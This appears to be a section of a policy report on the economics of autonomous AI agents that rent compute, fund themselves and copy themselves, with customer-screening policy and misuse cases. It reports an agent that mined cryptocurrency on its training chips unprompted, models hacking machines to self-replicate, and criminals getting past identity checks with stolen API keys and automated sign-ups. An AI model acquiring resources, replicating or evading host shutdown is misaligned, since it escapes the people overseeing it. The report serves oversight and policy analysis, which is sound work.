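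Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest clouds. They usually ask for an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and they bill customers after they have used the machines. This amounts to lending, so they tend to be careful with new customers. A new account often starts with a low limit on the most powerful chips, sometimes zero, and the customer has to request a higher one. An agent that works in a company's established account avoids most of these checks and limits.

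Smaller hosts specialise in GPUs. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises machines from $0.43 an hour with no contract, a one-hour minimum and a setup time of about 90 seconds. The company also lets programs order machines through an API, so once somebody has opened the account, an agent doesn't have to navigate a website.

On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, the machines belong to many owners, and prices can jump. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which tracks Vast.ai and a similar service, RunPod, listed 98 types of chip on 14 November 2026, the cheapest at 2.7 cents an hour. The lowest price for an A100, an older but still useful AI chip, had doubled in a week to 53 cents an hour. That was still far below the $1.35 that Massed Compute was charging in October (Mills, 2026, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*).

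Some markets for computing power run on a blockchain. On one of them, Akash, a customer describes the machine it wants, computer owners bid to supply it, and the customer pays from a deposit in a crypto wallet. Xu proposes that agents get all their compute this way, with smart contracts handling the auction and the payment. An anonymous agent with a funded wallet could plausibly use such a market.

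| Type of host | What a new customer usually needs | Main difficulty for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | Email address, phone number and payment card | Limits on powerful chips for new accounts |
| Small GPU host | An account, with a card or prepaid balance | Somebody has to open the account |
| Marketplace | An account, with a card or sometimes cryptocurrency | Unstable prices and unfamiliar owners |
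| Blockchain-based market | A crypto wallet with money in it | Unfamiliar owners and little recourse |

Renting from an unfamiliar owner is particularly risky for an agent that carries its own money. Whoever controls a computer can generally read its memory, including the key to a wallet, so the owner of a very cheap machine could empty the wallet of the agent that rented it. Xu suggests using chips with a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. These chips can also produce evidence that the right program is running in that area. An agent that insisted on them would have fewer machines to choose from.

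### Paying for a model or running one

An agent that pays a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI for model calls can use almost any cheap server, because its own program mostly passes messages back and forth. If it runs an open-weight model instead, it has to rent powerful chips.

A company that sells access to its model can cut the agent off, and it may notice something wrong because every request passes through its computers. Without a model, the agent's program can't decide anything, even if its server is still running and it still has money. It could switch to another company's model if it had set up an account and a way to switch in advance. Qu and colleagues point to services such as OpenRouter, which resell access to many models and accept cryptocurrency. The model's developer may then know only who the reseller is, but it can still refuse the requests.

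Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can take it back. An agent that runs one on rented chips depends on the host, which can switch off the machine but usually doesn't inspect what its customers run. If the agent has kept a copy of its files elsewhere, it can start again with another host.

This independence costs some ability. External estimates cited by AISI in late 2025 put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It can also cost a lot of money, because the model has to fit in the chips' memory:

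memory needed ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Parameters are the numbers that make up a trained model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 70 gigabytes and just fits on an H100, a widely rented Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes 500 gigabytes. That would fill more than six H100s, and running the model takes more memory, so an operator would normally rent a server with eight.

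A rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while a company that sells model access charges only for use. Mills measured an open model called Kolibri writing about 1,885 tokens a second. The seven agents that tried to run businesses for Bottleneck Labs wrote 7.2 million tokens in 72 hours, or about 28 a second combined. They also read 274 million tokens, and a more capable model would be slower than Kolibri, but a single agent with its own chips would probably still leave them idle much of the time. Running an open-weight model makes more financial sense for a group of agents that share a server.

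### What British government tests found

AISI has tested models on simplified versions of the tasks an agent would need to do to keep itself running. These tasks include passing a know-your-customer check, buying compute from a cloud company, obtaining a model's files, copying them to a new machine and keeping access to that machine.

On a set of 11 tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble copying themselves to a new machine and staying there.

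An agent that averages 60 percent across the 11 tasks could complete the whole sequence less often than that. For example, an agent that always passed seven of the tasks and always failed the other four would average 64 percent, but it would never succeed if it needed even one of those four to keep running.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so readers can't tell from its report how closely the simplified identity check resembles a bank's. A shorter summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself across the real internet, or that it would try. AISI had found no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously.

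These results are also old for this field. The report appeared on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and covers models released up to October 2025. Later reviews have added little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) published AISI's results for two models from before summer 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Both did well at obtaining compute, but their scores varied more in other areas.

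*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) compared two 2025 studies of whether models can copy themselves without help. One found weak evidence that they can, based on a few fairly complete scenarios, while the other tested many separate skills and found weak evidence that they can't. Neither study had an agent try to keep itself running through a realistic series of obstacles, such as having to acquire resources and avoid detection.

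Today's models are probably better at the technical parts. In AISI's tests, the success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent by mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. It is harder to guess how much better they have become at getting past identity checks, because programming skill doesn't necessarily help with those.

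### The break-even sum

Whether an agent can cover its own costs depends partly on the price of renting chips, and measures of that price differ. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An agent paying the median advertised price would spend about $19 a day more per chip than one paying the index price.

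Newer chips cost more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the estimated rental price of Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November.

The table shows what a day of continuous operation would cost. The rows for a company's model are based on the spending in Bottleneck Labs' two experiments.

| How the agent gets its model | Cost per day |
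|---|---|
| Open-weight model on one A100 at $1.35 an hour | $32 |
| Open-weight model on one H100 at $2.74 an hour | $66 |
| Company's model, average of the seven agents | $133 |
| Company's model, GutCheck agent | about $348 |
| Open-weight model on eight H100s | $526 |
| Open-weight model on eight B200s | $1,828 |

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports a loss of $447 in the 24 hours that GPT-5.6 Sol spent trying to promote GutCheck, an iPhone app. Only $99.50 of that left the agent's accounts, so the rest was presumably the cost of running the model. The agent read 320.7 million tokens that day, more than the combined total for seven later agents over three days, though those agents slept most of the time.

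Those seven agents cost about $2,800 in inference and spent another $360, for a total of about $3,160. The cheapest item on Qwen's unsolicited invoices was a $49 code audit. At that price, the agents would have needed 65 sales to break even, but they had 11 genuine visitors. If each visitor had bought one audit, the sales would have covered about 17 percent of the agents' costs.

Renting a server with eight H100s costs about $1,578 for 72 hours. If all seven agents could have shared an open-weight model on one such server, they would have saved more than $1,200 on inference. For a single agent, the server would have cost far more than its $400 share of the original inference bill. Even with lower inference costs, a business with no revenue would not be profitable.

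One of Claude Fable 5.2's businesses in MMM-Bench came closer. Rescheck Desk, which sold energy reports to builders, took in $316 in 77 hours, or about $98 a day, which is more than it costs to rent an H100. However, Andon Labs' published results show that the business lost $134 before any inference costs, and it probably spent most of its money on advertising. Running its model on one H100 for the 77 hours would have added about $211 in costs, raising the loss to about $345.

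Qu and colleagues' break-even condition has no separate term for the cost of finding customers. This is a serious omission for an agent that sells to the public, because the agent could cut its computing costs to almost nothing and still lose money on every customer.

### What falling prices change

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

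The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. It drops by about 66 percent per quarter at first, but by only about 32 percent per quarter two years later. The price of an older model therefore falls closer to 4.7-fold a year.

The table applies these rates to the seven agents' costs, assuming they do the same work and still spend $360 on other things.

| Inference prices | Inference cost | Total cost | $49 sales needed |
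|---|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | $2,800 | $3,160 | 65 |
| After a 4.7-fold fall | $596 | $956 | 20 |
| After a 13-fold fall | $215 | $575 | 12 |
| After two 13-fold falls | $17 | $377 | 8 |

After one 13-fold fall, inference would no longer be the largest cost. The agents would still have needed 12 sales from 11 visitors.

Benchmark prices are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge. One reader of their post argued that the price of finished work should fall more slowly than benchmark prices, since it includes retries, checking and a person who signs off on the result. An agent with no principal has nobody to sign off, which saves money but leaves more mistakes in what it sells. Another reader asked how much of the fall in prices comes from AI companies selling at a loss. If investors are subsidising the prices, an agent that barely breaks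 even could run out of money when the subsidy ends.

Chip rents have not fallen in the same way. Massed Compute raised the price of the L40S, a mid-range chip, from $0.88 to $0.97 an hour in September, and the H100, H200 and B200 all became more expensive in the last week of November. AI gets cheaper largely because newer models do the same work with less computing, so an agent on rented chips has to change its model to benefit. If it could replace a model that needs eight H100s with an equally good one that needs only one, its rent would drop from $526 to $66 a day.

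### Affording a second copy

An agent that breaks even can survive but not grow. To start a copy, it has to save enough to set the copy up and support it until it earns its own keep. The time this takes is

days to afford a copy = start-up budget ÷ (daily revenue − daily cost)

When an agent's surplus is small, a modest increase in revenue can make it grow much faster. Suppose an agent rents one H100 for $66 a day, and a copy would need 14 days to start earning. The agent would have to save $924 to cover the copy's rent for those days. If it earned $80 a day, it would have a surplus of $14 and would need 66 days to save that much. At $100 a day, it would need about 27 days.

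Copies also compete with one another, because making more of them doesn't create more demand. If customers spend $200 a day on what the agents sell, three copies with a chip each can cover their costs, but with a fourth, they would all lose money. The copies could share a chip or look for other kinds of work.

The world's chip supply would not limit the number of agents for some time. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. There may not be enough paid work for that many agents.

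Qu and colleagues distinguish an agent that funds itself from one that is hard to shut down. A group of copies can outlast the loss of any one machine, provided that

rate of starting new copies > rate at which hosts shut copies down

If each copy started another every 27 days on average, but hosts found and removed copies after an average of 20 days, the group would shrink and eventually disappear. Removing copies faster than the group can afford to replace them is therefore enough to stop it, even if some copies escape detection for a while. A group with a thin profit margin replaces copies slowly because it takes longer to earn the money for each new one.

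The copies might each keep their own earnings, share one wallet with the developer, or keep some and pass the surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, since someone has to want to build the system. With a shared wallet, the developer could stop the copies by withdrawing the money. Payments to a developer may help investigators find out who is behind the agents.

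### Compute that nobody paid for

An agent can break even much more easily if it uses computers it doesn't pay for. Researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an agent they were training had used the chips assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

Mining means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for newly created coins. The coins mined on an ordinary rented GPU are normally worth less than the rent. Criminals therefore often mine on hacked machines or stolen cloud accounts, where the victim pays the bill and any income is profit.

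*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests in which models copied themselves onto machines they had hacked. The most capable models, however, may need far more hardware than an ordinary victim owns. Stolen compute is also unreliable, because a victim who notices an unexpected bill or a slow server will shut the agent out. The agent then has to keep finding new victims, which depends on its skill at hacking rather than at business.

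### Should server companies check their customers?

Unlike banks, American server companies have had no general duty to check who their customers are, though they must obey sanctions and export controls. The US government has tried to introduce such a duty, originally because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets.

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of cloud companies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that covered both.

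The proposal would have required cloud companies to work out which customers were foreign and verify their identities. They would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run similar checks.

The department did not finish the rule before Biden left office. In January 2025 Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order remained in effect, so the identity checks still had a legal basis, but they did not come into force.

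Congress has since been more interested in China's access to chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government apply export controls to foreigners who use American chips over the internet, much as it already does to those who buy them. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, though a House vote alone doesn't make a bill law. Server companies would need to know who their foreign customers were to obey such controls. But the bill targets foreign companies and governments, so it would largely leave an agent with an American principal unaffected.

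Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a more targeted scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Server companies would verify customers who use more than a set amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The government would set the threshold with the industry and revise it as technology changed. One advantage they see over controls on chip sales is that a server company can suspend a customer at any time, whereas an exporter can't take back shipped chips. They also argue that the scheme would be cheap, because few customers use enough compute to train a leading model.

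That same feature would make it miss a self-funding agent. Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for reports on the largest models. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ a second, so eight of them running at full speed for a year would do

8 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²³

This is about one four-hundredth of the threshold. Egan and Heim designed their scheme to find people training powerful models, and running a model takes far less compute. A threshold low enough to catch a single agent would also catch many small firms, researchers and students. As models become more efficient, an agent of a given ability will need even less compute.

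A low threshold makes the usual objections to checking customers' identities much stronger. A check might cost a host a dollar or two, which hardly matters when the customer rents a thousand chips but is more than some marketplaces charge for an hour on an A100. This expense would be harder for small hosts to absorb than for Amazon. Journalists and dissidents also have good reasons to rent a server without handing over a passport, and a host that stores thousands of passport scans is an attractive target for thieves.

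Foreign hosts are probably the hardest problem. An agent needs only one host that doesn't check its customers, and if it pays in cryptocurrency, it can rent from a company in almost any country or from a stranger on a blockchain-based market. If American hosts checked everyone and others did not, the burden would fall mostly on honest customers, and some would take their business abroad. This objection is weaker for checks on very large customers, because few companies anywhere can supply thousands of advanced chips at once.

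Checks at sign-up also do little about an agent using an account a human provided, since a real person has already passed them, but they would give the host someone to contact when the agent misbehaves. A cheaper measure for small customers would be to require hosts to respond quickly to abuse reports and keep payment records for a while. An agent could still rent its first machine, but the host might shut the machine down sooner, and the records could help investigators trace the money that paid for it.

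## Why these skills matter for misuse in several fields

An AI agent that can open an account, pay a supplier and rent a server can use those skills to run a shop or commit fraud. Cyberattacks, fraud, covert influence campaigns and buying controlled biological materials all require some of the same steps. If agents became much better at one of these steps, all four kinds of misuse could become easier. How much easier depends largely on whether criminals already have another way to complete the step.

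### The steps that recur

| Field | Accounts | Payments | Servers | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Access to AI models and hosting companies | Renting machines, collecting ransoms | Running attacks, storing stolen data | Sellers of stolen logins and AI access |
| Fraud | Profiles that victims trust, accounts with payment companies | Collecting victims' money | Hosting fake shops or apps | Sellers of identities, people who appear on video |
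| Influence campaigns | Social media profiles | Wages, advertising, hosting | Running fake news sites | Freelance researchers, advertising agencies |
| Buying controlled biological materials | A customer account with the seller | Paying in a name the seller accepts | Hardly any | DNA synthesis firms, laboratory suppliers |

Each field also has its own difficult step that the table leaves out. A hacker has to find a way into a network, a fraudster has to win a victim's trust, a propagandist needs an audience, and someone who buys a biological material has to know how to work with it.

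Misuse in different fields sometimes relies on the same suppliers as well as the same steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved resellers, which sell access to AI models through fake accounts or stolen API keys (codes that identify which customer to bill). One reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account, and one of those customers used it to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A network of deceptive dating apps also bought its access from resellers.

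### The arithmetic of a shared step

If a plan needs every step to succeed, and the steps are independent, its chance of success is the product of their chances:

P(plan) = P(accounts) × P(payments) × P(servers) × P(suppliers) × P(everything else)

An agent's overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. If its chance of getting the necessary accounts rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, its overall chance also becomes eight times as large. This holds whatever the chances at the other steps are, so it applies in every field that requires such accounts.

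Now add a human helper who can supply the accounts 70 percent of the time, independently of the agent. The step fails only if both of them fail, so its chance of success is

with the weaker agent: 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.73

with the better agent: 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94

The agent has improved as much as before, but the plan's chance of success rises by a factor of only about 1.3. The table applies these figures to the four fields, using invented chances for all the other steps combined.

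| Field | All other steps | Agent alone: 0.1 → 0.8 | With helper: 0.73 → 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 20% | 2% → 16% | 14.6% → 18.8% |
| Fraud | 30% | 3% → 24% | 21.9% → 28.2% |
| Influence campaign | 10% | 1% → 8% | 7.3% → 9.4% |
| Biological purchase | 1% | 0.1% → 0.8% | 0.73% → 0.94% |

Finding a helper benefits the weaker agent almost as much as the whole improvement in skill. An agent's ability to open accounts therefore matters most when it has no principal, or when its principal is an amateur with no criminal contacts. For a professional whose usual supplier succeeds 95 percent of the time, the same improvement would raise the chance of success by only about 4 percent.

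Assuming that the agent and the helper fail independently is generous, because a fraud filter that catches the agent may also catch the helper. If the helper succeeded everywhere the weaker agent did, and the better agent everywhere the helper did, the chance of completing the step would rise from 0.7 to 0.8. Some plans can also skip a step. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't need an account with an AI company, so an agent's skill at opening one doesn't help them.

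### Criminals can already buy accounts

Sceptics can argue that agents add little, because criminals already buy accounts and servers cheaply. There is good evidence of such a market. Anthropic describes brokers who sell stolen API keys to resellers, who use each key until it runs out. One French-speaking criminal ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, with a map of the victims' addresses.

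Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published evidence for both sides in November 2026. Its paper *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, written by three staff members, reports a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI agents. The attackers had adapted software meant for testing an organisation's own defences, and ran it on cheap open models or through access from illegal resellers.

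*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found these tools gave a typical attacker no new capability and exploited no new weaknesses. But they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. Some of the reported rise could be because the attacks are noisy, which makes them easier to detect.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked an agent for a way in. The agent found one and used it within 90 minutes.

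An attacker using an open model needs a computer and the money to run it, but no account with the model's developer. An attacker who buys resold access pays a reseller, who supplies the account. Neither arrangement requires an agent to open an account, so the sceptics are right about that step.

Lower costs can increase the number of attacks even if the chance of success stays the same. Suppose a criminal has a 2 percent chance of extorting $10,000 from a small firm, which makes an attempt worth $200 on average. If each attempt takes $500 worth of a skilled person's time, the criminal loses an average of $300 per attempt and has no reason to target small firms. If an agent does the same work for $20, the criminal makes an average of $180 per attempt, and attacking thousands of small firms becomes profitable. Anthropic likewise argues that in the attacks it has seen, AI mainly lowers the cost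 and leaves the potential takings much the same.

### Attacks that ran on other people's accounts

In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and the companies that supply their software. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, whose owners unknowingly supplied the accounts and the money. The activist got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets, and also built a search engine that let anyone look up people linked to the targeted political movement.

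Criminals who appeared to belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, found AI keys on a victim's systems and switched their own work to those keys, using one for about three weeks. A stolen key saves the thief the cost of the model and makes the thief's activity look like the owner's. The thief also doesn't have to pass a sign-up check, because the owner has already opened the account.

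Another criminal, a Russian speaker, automated the process of opening accounts at exchanges and marketplaces. Bots filled in the forms, hired services solved the CAPTCHAs, and software handled the email confirmation and the identity check. The criminal kept the verified accounts for later use. In a separate scheme, the same criminal tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over the verified sessions.

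This case shows that automation can pass some real identity checks, which the tests of honest agents never reached. It is unclear how many attempts each account took, or how much of the work a language model did rather than ordinary software. The second scheme still depended on a real person with real documents.

A Russian espionage group came closer to having AI agents set up an entire operation. The agents researched and registered web addresses, set up the servers that sent deceptive emails, and watched for victims who fell for them. A human stepped in mostly to improve the agents' instructions. Anthropic linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Such a group presumably has its own money and accounts, so the agents mainly saved its staff time.

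### People an operation still needs

The dating-app case shows how much labour AI can replace. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps that claimed to have only human members. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas held conversations with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 169,000 a day. If a person could write 500 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 340 people to write as many.

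The studio still paid gig workers to make live video calls and follow users on social media, because this convinced users the apps were genuine. There was about one human profile for every three AI personas. Users supplied the money by buying coins inside the apps. Resellers supplied access to Claude, and the studio got its apps into the official stores by hiding some features from reviewers.

Other fraudsters also mix people and AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The network used an automated chatbot alongside people who typed requests into ChatGPT. The fraudsters supplied the ChatGPT accounts and sought money from the victims. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and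 impersonation.

**North Korean remote workers** depend even more on human helpers. They take remote technology jobs under false identities and send much of their pay to their government. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had banned accounts used to prepare material for what looked like deceptive job applications. OpenAI could not establish the users' nationality, but their behaviour resembled the North Korean schemes.

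The workers get the money as wages from their employers, and they often use the identities of real Americans. Accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them online so that the workers appear to be in the country. One accomplice, Christina Chapman, kept laptops at her home in Arizona and received wages on the workers' behalf. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, involved 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. In July 2025 a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

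Chapman's part in the scheme began in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so the workers did not need AI to get identities or bank accounts. AI helped them more with doing the jobs. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some North Korean workers held jobs at large technology companies even though they could not write basic code or professional English without Claude. Such workers previously needed years of training, which limited how many the government could place.

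Using fewer people also reduces the risk of exposure. If each of n accomplices independently has a chance q of informing the police or making a serious mistake, the chance that none of them does so is

P(nobody exposes the plan) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5 percent, a group of ten stays hidden about 60 percent of the time and a group of two about 90 percent. Replacing eight accomplices with agents would therefore make the plan about 1.5 times as likely to stay hidden, even if the agents were no better at the work than the accomplices. But agents leave records with the companies that run them. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered these operations through such records. Running an open-weight model on a private machine removes that source of evidence.

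An organiser can also employ people without trusting them. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. The staff, whom the operatives presumably paid, apparently did honest research and did not know who employed them. They produced much of the centre's published material, while the operatives used ChatGPT for other work, such as creating fake leaked documents. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, Iranian operatives ran a similar campaign using invented journalists. The formula should therefore count only people who know enough to expose the plan, and agents don't reduce that number by replacing staff who don't know about the plan.

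Getting accounts seems to be a minor obstacle for influence campaigns. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators linked to China who already had social media accounts and asked ChatGPT for code to log in to them automatically. A French advertising agency that Anthropic investigated ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenting accounts. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone seemed to read them.

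The agency ran the campaign through its own Claude account and changed its political position to suit whoever was paying, although Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were. Like many of the agents that tried to run real businesses, it could produce material but not attract an audience. The campaigns that reached the most people used established state broadcasters. More fake accounts would probably have made little difference to the other campaigns.

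### Where a check can stop several kinds of misuse

Defenders can also take advantage of a step that several kinds of misuse share. A payment company or server company can notice a stolen card without knowing whether the customer is planning fraud or an influence campaign. It can then refuse the customer, freeze the account or help investigators trace the money.

Refusing a customer is the only one of these measures that takes effect before any harm, but the customer can try another company. Freezing accounts works best against fraud and ransom, because the criminal has to collect money and then move it somewhere they can use it. It has less effect on espionage and influence campaigns, which mostly spend money and can replace a lost account. Tracing is slower, but it can show who paid for an operation and connect cases that look unrelated.

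Anthropic found that the account behind the orthopoxvirus application logged in through the same connections as a group of fake accounts the company had already banned. When Anthropic investigated Alibaba, a Chinese company that used Claude's answers to train its own models, it also found accounts that carried requests from two other Chinese AI developers. Closing a shared supplier can therefore disrupt several customers at once, but the disruption may be brief. When Anthropic banned a pool of almost 5,000 fake accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

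The earlier arithmetic also shows which checks are worth strengthening. A check that reduced the better agent's chance of getting an account from 0.8 to 0.1 would make a plan that relied on the agent alone eight times less likely to succeed. With the human helper, the step would fall only from 0.94 to 0.73, or by about 22 percent. If the check also halved the helper's chance to 0.35, the result would be

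1 − 0.9 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42

That is a fall of about 56 percent. Tests that check whether a customer is human are therefore weak protection against an agent with an accomplice. A company also needs to look for accounts that people have sold, lent or lost to thieves. Prosecuting people who host laptops and shutting down resellers both make accomplices harder to find.

Sign-up checks don't catch a thief who uses someone else's API key. An AI company can look for sudden changes in a key's usage, and customers can set spending limits on their keys. With an open-weight model, only the company renting out the servers can check the customer, and an attacker who owns suitable chips doesn't need to rent servers.

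### Customer screening by DNA synthesis firms

DNA synthesis firms make DNA to order. A researcher sends a genetic sequence and receives the DNA by post, usually for ordinary work such as developing a vaccine or a medical test. Some sequences come from dangerous viruses or code for toxins, so many firms screen both the sequence and the customer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agree to do both.

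Software first compares the sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins. The firm checks the customer much as a bank would, but also establishes where the customer works. If the sequence is a concern, the firm also asks what the DNA is for and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to use it. The same sequence may be suitable to sell to a vaccine laboratory but not to an unknown buyer with a home address.

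An agent could fill in a firm's order form, pay, and write a convincing description of a research project. It would have much more trouble if the firm contacted the institution named in the order and asked whether it knew the customer. A human helper who worked at a real laboratory would pass that check more easily, so some firms also ask about the particular project.

In an FBI-approved test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Fragments are not a working virus, but the result showed that many suppliers' screening was weak. The buyers were human, so getting past the screening did not require AI agents.

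That year the US government published a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy only from firms that screen. The framework relied on research funding, so it did not require firms to screen orders from privately funded customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

None of the biological cases in the parts of the picture that AI companies have made public shows an agent buying controlled material.

 

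In the orthopoxvirus case, a reseller supplied the account, and the application described work at a state-associated laboratory that already had access to high-containment facilities. Customer screening might not have stopped the laboratory, because its identity was genuine. For an amateur, laboratory skill would probably remain the main barrier even if an agent could place the order. A very small chance multiplied by eight is still small, but the possible harm is great enough that an inexpensive check can be worthwhile.

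Anthropic, like the DNA firms, has difficulty judging what a customer intends. One researcher used Claude to design variants of animal venoms. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the work could also have produced paralysing toxins. Anthropic's filters let most of it through because they mainly screen for help with known biological weapons. The company concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has verified as legitimate.

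### What checks cost honest users

As with scam checks on shops, false alarms can outnumber the criminals caught. Suppose a company receives a million applications, 1,000 of them from criminals, and its check catches 80 percent of the criminals but wrongly refuses 2 percent of everyone else. It stops 800 criminals and turns away 19,980 honest applicants, or about 25 for each criminal stopped.

If each check costs $1 and each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $50 in lost time and business, the total is about $2 million, or roughly $2,500 per criminal stopped. That could be worth it for bank accounts that criminals would use to collect ransoms, but not for free email accounts. If half of the refused criminals opened an account elsewhere, the cost of keeping one from getting an account would double to about $5,000.

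These burdens fall unevenly. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, so a check that requires a passport excludes them even if they are honest. A DNA firm can quickly verify a professor at a large university, but a new company or a small laboratory in a poor country may wait longer for the same material. Rules based on location can also exclude legitimate researchers. Anthropic banned the venom researcher for using Claude from an unsupported region, and it is hard to know whether that prevented harm or delayed a new painkiller.

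Stored identity records are at real risk of theft. The ShinyHunters affiliates took hundreds of thousands of national identifiers from one technology company, and the Russian espionage group took more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Where the law allows it, companies can reduce this risk by recording that a customer passed the identity check and deleting the passport scan.
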